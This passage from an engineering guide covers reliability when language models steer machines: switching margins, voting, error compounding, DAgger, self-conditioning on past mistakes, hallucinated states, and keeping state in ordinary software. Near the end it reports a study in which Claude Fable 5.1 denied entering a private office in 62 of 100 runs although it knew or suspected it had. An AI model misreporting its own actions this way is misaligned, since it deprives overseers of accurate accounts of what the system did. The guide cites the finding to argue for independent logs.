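The simplest remedy is for the cart to query the model once and keep that answer until it has passed the ladder or finds the new route blocked. The cart may then miss a better route that opens up in the meantime.

If the software has to keep asking, it can require a new choice to beat the current one by a margin. Thermostats work this way: one set to 20 °C might switch the furnace on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, so that it doesn't switch constantly at 20. For the cart, the rule would be

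change route if (length of current route − length of new route) > m

where *m* is the switching margin in metres. Suppose the left detour is really 1 metre shorter, but the estimated difference varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Without a margin, the software prefers the right detour in 31% of calls, and the choice changes about every 2.3 seconds. With a margin of 5 metres, a cart that is going left switches in about 1 call in 740, or once in 12 minutes.

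The drawback of the margin is that the cart ignores routes up to 5 metres shorter than its current one, which would save up to 3.3 seconds at its full speed of 1.5 m/s. If it starts on the right, it will stay there for 44 calls on average. The margin shouldn't apply when the current route is blocked, or to any decision to brake.

A margin can be used only if the model returns numbers to compare. If it returns only a direction, the software can wait for the same new answer three times in a row, which delays every justified change by two seconds. If a stray "right" has a probability of 10%, three in a row occur on average only once in about 1,100 calls. If the probability is 50%, they occur once in 14 calls, so the rule does little for the close decisions that cause most of the trouble.

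Voting has the same weakness. With three calls and a majority vote, an answer with a probability of 10% wins 2.8% of the time, but one with a probability of 45% still wins 42.5% of the time. Voting also triples the cost of the calls, though the software can act as soon as two answers agree, without waiting for the slowest call.

A constrained output format limits the answer to a fixed form, such as one direction from a list and one speed. This removes differences in wording and leaves fewer tokens in which the answer can diverge, but the model can still choose either direction. The list also needs an entry for "none of these", or the model will have to pick a route when neither is passable. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a strict setting that makes the model's commands match a given form. According to the same guide, developers can no longer force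 the model to issue a command, so the cart's software must handle answers without one.

Pinning a version means requesting one exact model instead of whichever is newest. The team should also set the reasoning effort explicitly and record any fingerprint the provider returns. A pinned model misses later improvements, and the team has to retest if the provider withdraws it. Running an open model on the team's own hardware also fixes the serving software, but the team has to buy and maintain that hardware.

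### Measuring how often the action changes

Comparing output texts greatly exaggerates the variation that matters for control. Xin and colleagues gave two models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three different server loads. With SGLang's standard settings, one model's text changed on 790 problems but its final answer changed on only 33. For the other model, the figures were 484 and 16. But each of these problems has a single right answer, so a machine's actions may change more often when, for example, two routes are equally good.

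Average scores don't show the variation. The first model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% under all three loads, a difference of four problems, even though 33 answers changed.

A team can measure repeatability for its own machine as follows:

1. Record complete inputs from real or simulated runs, including images, history and settings. Include plenty of close decisions.
2. Send each input to the model many times, for example 50.
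3. Convert every answer into an action with the same code that the machine uses, and count speeds as equal if the difference wouldn't matter.
4. For each input, calculate how often two answers lead to different actions.

If an input produces "left" 45 times and "right" 5 times, 18% of the possible pairs differ. This is also roughly how often consecutive calls would disagree if the cart stayed in that situation. An average over all inputs can hide the unstable ones. If 980 inputs always give the same action and 20 give either of two actions with equal probability, the average disagreement is only 1%, but the cart will keep switching between actions in each of those 20 situations. Getting the same action 50 times doesn't prove that the model never varies, so the team should report a confidence interval.

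Varying one thing at a time helps to find the cause:

| Test | What the differences come from |
| --- | --- |
| Same input, normal temperature, no other requests | Random sampling |
| Same input, temperature zero, light and heavy load | Rounding errors |
| Same input and settings, a week later | Changes by the provider, on top of normal variation |
| Readings shifted by typical sensor noise, or reworded instructions | Sensitivity to the input |

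The first two tests need a server that the team controls. If the model uses tools such as a map search, the tools should return fixed results during the test. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools of this kind, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model. It kept the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure the models as people use them.

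The team should also check that its settings take effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), the service running Gemini 3 Pro did not fully apply the temperature of 0.7 unless the request also changed a second sampling setting. Before the researchers corrected this, the model took identical series of actions in more than 99% of runs. Afterward, it took an average of 3.2 different series of actions per question.

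### Repeatable but wrong

Repeatability helps with debugging. If the cart turns into the wrong aisle, an engineer can replay the recorded input, get the same answer and remove parts of the prompt until the answer changes. Repeatability also makes it easier to interpret regression tests, which check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. If a new prompt changes 20 of 1,319 answers on a repeatable server, the team knows that the prompt is responsible. It can't tell on the server where load alone changed 33. The test server and the cart need the same setup, because a repeatable test server may never reproduce an error that occurred on an ordinary one.

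But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode produced identical texts under all three loads, and the first model got the same 84 problems wrong each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Gemini 3 Pro at temperature zero averaged 1.0 distinct series of actions per question over five runs and answered 75% correctly. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, averaged 2.3 and answered 82% correctly. Voting can also make errors more consistent. If each call is wrong 90% of the time, a majority vote of three calls is wrong 97% of the time.

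Temperature zero can also hide a close decision. A model that gives "left" a 55% probability and "right" 45% will answer "left" almost every time, just as it would if "left" had 99%. Repeated calls at a higher temperature would reveal the difference, and the cart could then slow down or ask a person. But if the model gives a wrong action a high probability, those calls will also agree, so the team still has to compare the chosen actions with the correct ones.

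## How errors add up over many cycles

The warehouse cart calls its model 3,600 times an hour, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would give it an average of 3.6 wrong answers an hour. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of *N* right answers in a row is then pᴺ. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of an hour with no wrong answers is 2.7%.

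The same formula gives the error rate the cart needs:

highest acceptable error rate = 1 − s^(1/N)

where *s* is the desired chance of an hour without errors. For a 99% chance, the model can be wrong about 2.8 times in a million calls, a rate that takes roughly a million error-free test calls to demonstrate.

| Right answers per call | Chance of an hour without errors | Time until an error is as likely as not |
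| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Practically zero | 1 minute |
| 99.9% | 2.7% | 12 minutes |
| 99.99% | 70% | 1.9 hours |
| 99.999% | 96% | 19 hours |
| 99.99972% | 99% | 2.9 days |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes the typical error-free run ten times as long.

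The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error causes failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats it only as a baseline, because a system can recover from an error and dependence between errors can make the true figure much higher or lower than pᴺ.

### When feedback repairs the error

Feedback often gives a control loop a chance to undo a mistake. If the model sets the cart's speed slightly too high, the next call can lower it a second later. If feedback corrects 99% of errors before they matter, only 1 call in 100,000 causes trouble, and the chance of an hour without trouble rises from 2.7% to about 96%. Raising that chance to 99% would require correcting about 99.7% of errors.

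Whether a correction comes in time depends on how quickly the error does harm. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model that has three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails for good with probability *b*. The share of errors that the system corrects is therefore

r/(r + b)

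If a wrong course has a 0.5% chance of causing a collision each second, the loop needs about a 50% chance of correcting it each second to have a 99% chance of correcting it before a collision. In an example with *q* at 3% and *b* at 5%, Wang and colleagues calculate that raising *r* from 0 to 25% increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

Good feedback seems to matter more than noticing the mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, because the terminal's feedback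 was less useful for finding and confirming a fix. A cart gets good feedback about its speed and position, but perhaps none about whether it has picked up the right box.

Long runs can therefore go much better than the baseline predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of dependent requests to software services. Multiplying the success rates measured separately for each link predicted that agents would complete 41.4% of 20-link chains, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which doesn't recheck every intermediate answer in a chain, so the result is weak evidence of how much the agents repaired. A control loop is scored similarly, though, since a wrong speed that causes no harm doesn't count as a failure.

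Feedback can't repair an irreversible action. If the cart knocks over a shelf, a perfect answer one second later makes no difference.

### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Researchers worked out the theory of this for imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, as many VLAs do. A driving model that drifts towards the edge of a road may not have learned how to steer back, because the expert never drifted there.

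Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in situations the expert encounters, *T* the number of steps, and the cost of each step a number between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²·ε

The number of wrong steps can grow with the square of *T* because one mistake can make all the later steps wrong too. The first mistake happens at any given step with a probability of about ε. If the imitator never recovers, all the remaining steps, up to *T* of them, are also wrong. Adding this up over the *T* steps where the first mistake could happen gives about *T*²ε/2 wrong steps, as long as that total is small compared with *T*.

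With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an imitator that never recovers from an error averages about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 steps and 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the errors. Over the cart's 3,600 calls, it would be wrong on an average of about 2,630, or 44 minutes of the hour, compared with 3.6 calls if errors were independent.

This is a worst case, although there are problems where the cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It changes the training data as follows:

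1. Record an expert doing the task and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat, then keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

The training data now includes the model's own mistakes and ways to recover from them. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost grows as *u*·*T*·ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model gets into, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can wreck the machine, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the extra cost again grows with *T*².

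Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. The model steered five times a second, using a small version of the game image. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each of which added one lap.

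In *Super Mario Bros.*, a model trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of what to do when Mario was right next to one. DAgger fixed this too, by collecting examples in which Mario was already stuck.

Smooth physical movements can be harder to imitate than choices from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system with a simple expert. With discrete actions, such as "left" or "right", the growth is at most polynomial, like the squared growth described above. The exponential result applies to particular kinds of policy, not to every robot model. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies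 two ways to avoid this growth. One is to use action chunks, which may therefore limit error growth as well as hide latency. The other is to collect demonstrations that deliberately stray from the expert's usual path.

A team can use DAgger only if it can retrain the model, has an expert to label the new situations, and can safely let the model make mistakes. For a cart, that means training in a simulator or an empty warehouse. A team that rents a general language model usually can't retrain it this way. Errors in the text of such a model's earlier answers can also lead it to make more errors.

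### Past mistakes in the prompt

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, so they gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

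Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate per turn also rose during the task, even though every turn was equally easy.

The rise in errors could come from the longer prompt or from the earlier mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an answer counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to a wrong total.

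With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with a clean history but still got worse when it contained mistakes. This is probably because models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a text that already contains many.

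Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Shortening the history helped the models that answered directly, but telling them to check their earlier work gave mixed results. The checks used up space in the prompt and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

A short history works well for the cart because new measurements contain most of the information the model needs. It would work poorly for tasks that depend on information the model can no longer measure, such as which boxes it has already inspected.

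### What newer models do

Later studies suggest that reasoning reduces the problem without always removing it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On a set of 13 competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution had these effects:

| Model | Correct without a wrong solution | Correct with one |
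| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little, and nothing on some of the other problem sets. But across the study, labeling the solution as wrong did not reliably prevent the damage. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts still resembled the faulty ones in structure. The difference from Sinha and colleagues' result may come from the instructions. Cheng and colleagues told the models to study the wrong solution, while the Qwen3 models could ignore the history of old totals and just do the next sum.

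*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that reasoning models are more accurate overall but still do worse after earlier mistakes. The effect varied by task and was weaker for code. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that the more failed answers a prompt contained, the more likely models were to repeat them, even when the researchers had picked the wrong answers at random. Training on prompts with artificial errors made models considerably more robust. Like DAgger, this method puts mistakes into the training data so that the model can learn to continue correctly after them.

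Records of agents at work show a much larger effect. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A difficult task can produce several errors in a row, so these numbers don't prove that one error caused the next. However, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that held the model and task fixed, in which one unusual tool call still raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. Difficulty therefore probably explains only some of the clustering.

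Clustering makes error-free runs more common because the same number of errors falls into fewer runs. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong overall. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would contain none. With the measured clustering, about 43% would. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and attributed this to positive correlation between errors. But correlation alone can't cause the faster decline if the average error rate stays the same. An error rate that rises during the run can cause it, and self-conditioning would produce such a rise.

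Ten errors in a row are usually worse for a machine than ten scattered ones. A correct command can undo one second of bad driving, but the cart travels 15 metres if the errors continue for ten seconds at full speed. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so a team using it would have to repeat the measurements.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system can reach an extremely low error rate with an ordinary model. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one error in 1,000 moves would make more than a thousand errors.

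Their system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves and makes separate model calls for each. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. No call includes the history of earlier answers, so old mistakes can't build up in the prompt. *LEAD* (2026) supports this design, finding that isolating the steps contributed more to reliability than shortening the context did.

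For each move, MAKER collects answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing all one million moves would be about 99.9%. Longer tasks need only slightly more votes, because the required *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

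MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 1 in 10 once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers mattered most for moves where several votes were wrong together, which happened more often than it would if errors were independent.

MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated the bottom disk as the top one.

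The puzzle is a much easier case than a plant in several respects:

- **Rules:** every move has one right answer, and the researchers could calculate it in advance to measure the error rate. Two routes around a ladder may be equally good, which splits the vote.
- **Measurements:** the position of the disks is exact. If a dirty sensor misses a pallet, every vote uses the same false reading, and the errors are no longer independent.
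- **Time:** the disks wait. A cart keeps moving while the votes come in, and a lead of three votes has no guaranteed finishing time.

Even when all three calls agree, the cart has to wait for the slowest one. If 1% of calls are late, about 3% of votes will be late. A time limit on voting can again leave the cart with no command to act on.

The puzzle is harder in one respect, because a single wrong move counts as failure while a cart can correct its course. A short program solves the puzzle perfectly, so it belongs in ordinary code under the decision rule for placing models. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and use the puzzle only to test reliable execution. The cart's designer can still use small, separate decisions and avoid repairing suspicious answers. However, the software should take the cart's position from its sensors rather than from the model's previous answer, because the cart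 may never have reached the position in that answer.

### Finding the pattern in logs

A team can choose the right remedy if it knows how the model's errors depend on one another. To find out, it needs to check every logged call for errors, perhaps against a slower route planner that works offline with a complete map. It also needs to record what the machine did after each call, because the model's answers alone don't show whether feedback corrected an error.

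Rahman and colleagues' stickiness ratio is a good first measurement:

chance of an error after a wrong answer / chance of an error after a right answer

Suppose a log of 100,000 calls contains 100 errors, and 30 of them directly follow another error. The chance of an error is 30% after a wrong answer and about 0.07% after a right one, a ratio of about 430. If errors were independent, the ratio would be close to 1, and the log would probably contain no consecutive errors.

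The ratio doesn't show whether the cart recovers from errors, because errors can be independent even when the cart recovers from each one. To check for recovery, the team should measure how far the cart is from its proper course 1, 5 and 10 seconds after each error.

| What to check | Independent, no repair | Self-correcting | Self-reinforcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stickiness ratio | About 1 | Often about 1 | Well above 1 |
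| Distance from the proper course after an error | Stays about the same | Shrinks within a few cycles | Often grows |
| Hours without harm | About as many as pᴺ predicts | More than pᴺ predicts | Depends on how errors cluster |

A mixture of easy and difficult hours can produce these patterns even when the errors within each hour are independent. Suppose the error rate is 0.02% in quiet hours and 0.18% in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is 0.1%, but 24% of hours are free of errors, compared with 2.7% at a constant 0.1% rate, and the stickiness ratio is about 1.6. The team should therefore compare similar hours, aisles and loads before drawing conclusions.

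To find out whether errors really cause more errors, the team can replay situations in a simulator and change one thing at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did with their artificial histories:

| Cart's starting position | Earlier answers in the prompt | What extra errors would point to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | All right | Nothing, as this is the baseline |
| Normal | Some wrong | Self-conditioning |
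| Off course | All right | An unfamiliar situation |
| Off course | Some wrong | Both causes together |

The histories have to make sense. For the third row, the prompt could include a worker pushing the cart off course, to explain why the cart isn't where the earlier answers would have put it.

If wrong answers in the prompt cause the extra errors, the software can remove those answers or shorten the history. If unfamiliar positions cause them, the team can add recovery examples to the training data, or have simple code return the cart to its route before calling the model again. If neither raises the error rate, voting or a more accurate model is more likely to help.

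## When the model acts on a state that is not real

Some wrong answers in the prompt also give the model a false picture of the machine. If the history places the cart in aisle 5 when it is still outside, the model can reason perfectly and still send it to the wrong shelf. A hallucinated state is a condition of the plant that the model treats as real although the measurements do not support it. It can arise from four different faults:

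| Fault | Example in the cart | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading a sensor | The camera shows a pallet straight ahead, and the model places it to one side | A forward distance reading |
| Assuming that a command succeeded | The model orders a turn and continues as if the cart had turned | The cart's heading afterwards |
| Relying on an old observation | An image from 20 seconds ago shows a clear aisle, but a worker has since left a ladder there | The age of the image |
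| Inventing a value | The model gives the load as 40 kilograms, although the cart has no scale | A list of what the sensors measure |

The sensors work correctly in all four cases. If a dirty sensor instead reports that an occupied aisle is empty, the measurements support the false state, and the designer needs a second sensor.

Old observations that stay in the prompt after the scene has changed can mislead even a very fast model. In their tests with camera images, Berman and colleagues kept every earlier image in the prompt with the new one.

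### A turn that never happened

Suppose the cart is driving east along a cross-aisle, with the entrances to the numbered aisles 4 metres apart on its left. It has to collect a box 12 metres up aisle 5, which runs north.

1. At the entrance to aisle 5, the model orders a left turn.
2. A trolley is standing in the entrance, so the braking code stops the cart before it turns.
3. The software writes "turned left into aisle 5" in the history, because it logs every command as completed when it sends it.
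4. The model reads this entry and orders the cart to drive 12 metres forward.
5. The cart still faces east and the cross-aisle is clear, so it drives 12 metres and stops at the entrance to aisle 8.
6. The model reports that the cart has reached the box and asks a worker to load it.

Every instruction after the third step would have been correct if the cart had been in aisle 5. The drive takes 8 seconds and the model is called once a second, so it adds about eight more entries to the history, such as "6 metres into aisle 5". These entries are consistent with each other, but they all depend on the same false entry.

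Much of the feedback is also consistent with the cart being in aisle 5. The wheel sensors correctly measure 12 metres, and the distance sensors correctly detect no obstacles. The software needs a measurement that would differ between the two places to detect the error. The cart's heading would be enough, since it should be north in aisle 5 but is east.

### The robot dog in the office

Berman and colleagues compared ways to connect models to simulated robots, and also had models steer a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, around an office. In some runs, the software drew a cross at the centre of the camera image to help the model aim. Claude Opus 4.6 used the cross to correct the robot's course in one hallway. It detected that the hallway was drifting to the left of the cross and inferred that the robot was facing too far right.

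In another run, a small bin was directly in front of the robot. Opus 4.6 recognised the bin but reasoned that it was out of the way because it appeared to the left of the cross. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened.

The models also had to find a table marked with a large blue X and walk the robot to within a metre of it. The table was about 25 feet away and behind the robot at the start. In most failures, the robot stopped too early. But some older models missed the table and kept reporting that they were getting nearer while the robot moved away. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. The researchers stopped the robot before it did any damage.

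The camera worked properly in these incidents. The reflection, for example, was an accurate image of the table, but the model misjudged where the table was. Models made a different error when the researchers asked them to take the robot once around the office corridors, which none managed. Sometimes a model acted as if the robot were well inside a corridor it had not entered, then turned again or went the wrong way, much like the cart outside aisle 5.

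Berman and colleagues ran too few physical trials to estimate how often any of this happens, and stronger models have appeared since. However, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that newer Claude models also misunderstand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of a situation, but often misunderstood the same situation when they controlled the robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

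### What a compass adds

Berman and colleagues tried several navigation aids for the four-legged robot on eleven simulated tasks, such as getting through a maze or returning to the start from memory. The most useful was a "compass", a line of text with each camera image that gave the robot's heading in degrees. It improved the average score of every configuration they tested.

Extra pictures helped much less. A coloured depth map made little difference overall and slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. Replacing the forward view with one from a camera behind the robot raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered that of Opus 4.6 by 3.6. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was. A heading gives the model part of that information without requiring it to interpret a picture.

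Language models can lose track of very simple movements. In tests for *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model steering a robot vacuum turned it 45 degrees one way, then 90 degrees the other way twice, and reported that it was lost. Ordinary code could have calculated with two subtractions that the robot was 135 degrees from its starting direction.

The compass result comes from a simulator, which provides the exact heading. A magnetic compass among steel shelves can be badly wrong, so a real cart would need to combine its reading with other measurements, such as the turning rate from a gyroscope.

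### Removing feedback and history

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which information GPT-6 Astra needed by removing one kind at a time. They used RoboColiseum, the robot benchmark on which simulated tasks took about half an hour each. When the software stopped giving Astra the difference between the requested and actual movements, Astra needed about twice as many decisions and completed eight of ten tasks instead of nine.

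Astra still received current images and the arm's measured position, so it could have worked out the difference itself, but evidently it often didn't, or did so badly. The arm made only 23% more movement steps, so most of the extra decisions produced little movement. The fall from 90% to 80% is one task out of ten, each attempted once, so it could easily be chance. The doubling of decisions is better evidence that the feedback helped, although one or two long runs can strongly affect an average of ten.

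Huang and colleagues tested Astra with and without its history, the record of earlier decisions and their results. The task was to put a block into a box from four starting layouts. Astra succeeded in all four with the history and in two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block, then repeatedly tried the same unsuccessful placement. These two runs lasted 208 and 199 minutes, compared with 84 and 47 minutes for the same layouts with the history.

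Eight runs are too few to rule out chance. If two of them were going to fail anyway, both would fall in the group without history 21% of the time. Still, the repeated placements fit the explanation well, because a model that isn't given its last attempt has no information that would lead it to try something else.

Berman and colleagues deleted most of the models' history, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. This is compatible with the Astra result, because Astra had lost even its most recent attempts. For the cart, the two results suggest keeping the last few actions with their measured results and dropping older ones.

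Measured distances helped too. Without a depth sensor, Astra had to estimate positions from ordinary images. It again completed eight tasks instead of nine and needed a third more movement steps. On a real robot, its attempts to fold a towel failed until the researchers added depth readings. Plausible but inaccurate estimates from images are common enough that a benchmark, QuantiPhy, tests for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy* describes the benchmark's purpose as moving models beyond "linguistic plausibility" towards numerical accuracy.

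Poor images can reduce a model's performance much more than missing feedback does. When Huang and colleagues dropped camera frames, covered part of the lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 0.96 to 0.18. Astra's fell from 0.99 to 0.68, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.97 to 0.76. A team should therefore test its chosen model on bad images as well as good ones.

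All these comparisons except the towel folding were run in simulation. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between its simulated task scores and scores on real robots, over 22 pairs of tests. That makes the overall scores more credible, but none of the 22 pairs tested the effect of removing feedback or history.

### Whether models admit that they don't know

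A model could avoid inventing values by admitting that it doesn't know them. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this on AA-Omniscience, a quiz about facts. Artificial Analysis, which runs the quiz, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate".

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort in November 2026. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

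These rates cover only the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest gives two or three. How much a model knows is therefore separate from its ability to hold back when it doesn't know. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same quiz, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

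The quiz is only indirect evidence about a control loop, because it tests recall from training, while the cart's model has to work from the latest measurements. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure of a date may still be confidently wrong about where a bin is. Astra guessed often on the quiz but still led the firm's robot-arm test in November with a score of 79, four points ahead of Fable 5.2. However, the robot-arm scores measure completed work and don't count false states that did no harm.

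A team can test the cart's model more directly by taking recorded prompts, deleting one reading from each and asking the model for the missing value. The share of answers that contain a number is the rate at which the model invents that reading. The team should also test prompts that still have an old value in their history, since the model may copy it and present it as current.

### Keeping the state outside the model

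The most important defence is to store the state of the machine in ordinary software, which updates it only from measurements and calculations based on them. The model can read this record and propose actions but can't change it. After the blocked turn, the cart's record might contain:

| Quantity | Value | Source | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Cross-aisle, at the entrance to aisle 5 | Floor marker | 0.1 s |
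| Heading | 91° (east) | Gyroscope and compass | 0.1 s |
| Last command | Turn left into aisle 5: failed | Heading changed by 1° | 0.4 s |
| Entrance to aisle 5 | Blocked | Distance sensor | 0.1 s |
| Weight of load | Unknown | No sensor | – |

With this record in the prompt, the model has no reason to order the cart to move 12 metres forward. If it does so anyway, the next call starts from the cart's true location, and the error doesn't spread through the history.

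The software shouldn't accept the model's own account as evidence, even if the model usually understands the situation. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. A log of the robot's position would have shown whether the robot went in.

Each value needs a timestamp and a maximum age. A reasonable limit is

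maximum age = largest acceptable error / fastest rate of change

If a cart needs to know its position to within 0.3 metres and drives at 1.5 m/s, a position reading expires after 0.2 seconds, while the location of a shelf can stay valid for months. Giving the model a reading's age, such as "0.1 seconds old", is better than giving it a clock time, because the model then doesn't have to subtract. The software should also delete expired values from the prompt. Labelling them "out of date" may not be enough, because reasoning models still did worse after seeing solutions that researchers had labelled as wrong.

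Even a position that is current when a call starts can be out of date when the answer arrives. If the answer takes 3 seconds, the cart can travel 4.5 metres in that time. The software can deal with this by attaching conditions to the answer. For "turn left into aisle 5", the conditions are that the cart is at that entrance and the entrance is clear. Code checks both against the latest measurements immediately before the turn, and discards the answer if either is false.

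### Confirming each action by measurement

The error began when the cart's software recorded a command as a result. Huang and colleagues' control software, Agent2Act, avoids this by storing the model's proposed action, the software's command and the robot's actual movement as separate entries. The cart's software could likewise list the turn as "requested" and change that to "confirmed" only when the sensors show that it happened, or to "failed" if they don't show it within a few seconds.

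To decide whether the turn happened, the software compares two numbers:

discrepancy = measured change − predicted change

A left turn should change the heading by −90°. If the measured change is −87°, the discrepancy is 3°. For the blocked turn, the heading changed by 1° and the discrepancy is 91°.

Sensor noise determines how much discrepancy to allow. Suppose each heading reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2°. The measured change is the difference between two readings, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 2.8°. With a limit of 10°, noise alone would make the software reject about 1 perfect turn in 2,500, while a blocked turn would exceed the limit by a wide margin.

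The heading alone can't confirm that the cart is in the right aisle, because a turn into aisle 6 also changes the heading by −90°. The distance travelled can help, but if the wheel sensors are off by 2%, the error reaches 2 metres after 100 metres of travel, and the entrances are only 4 metres apart. A floor marker at each entrance would identify the aisle.

The model must predict the result of a movement before the movement starts, or it can adjust the prediction to fit what happened. Agent2Act has the model state an expected, observable outcome with every proposal. The model itself then compares this outcome with the next observation, which is useful for outcomes that are hard to express as a number. If the outcome can be expressed as a number, code can make the comparison more reliably.

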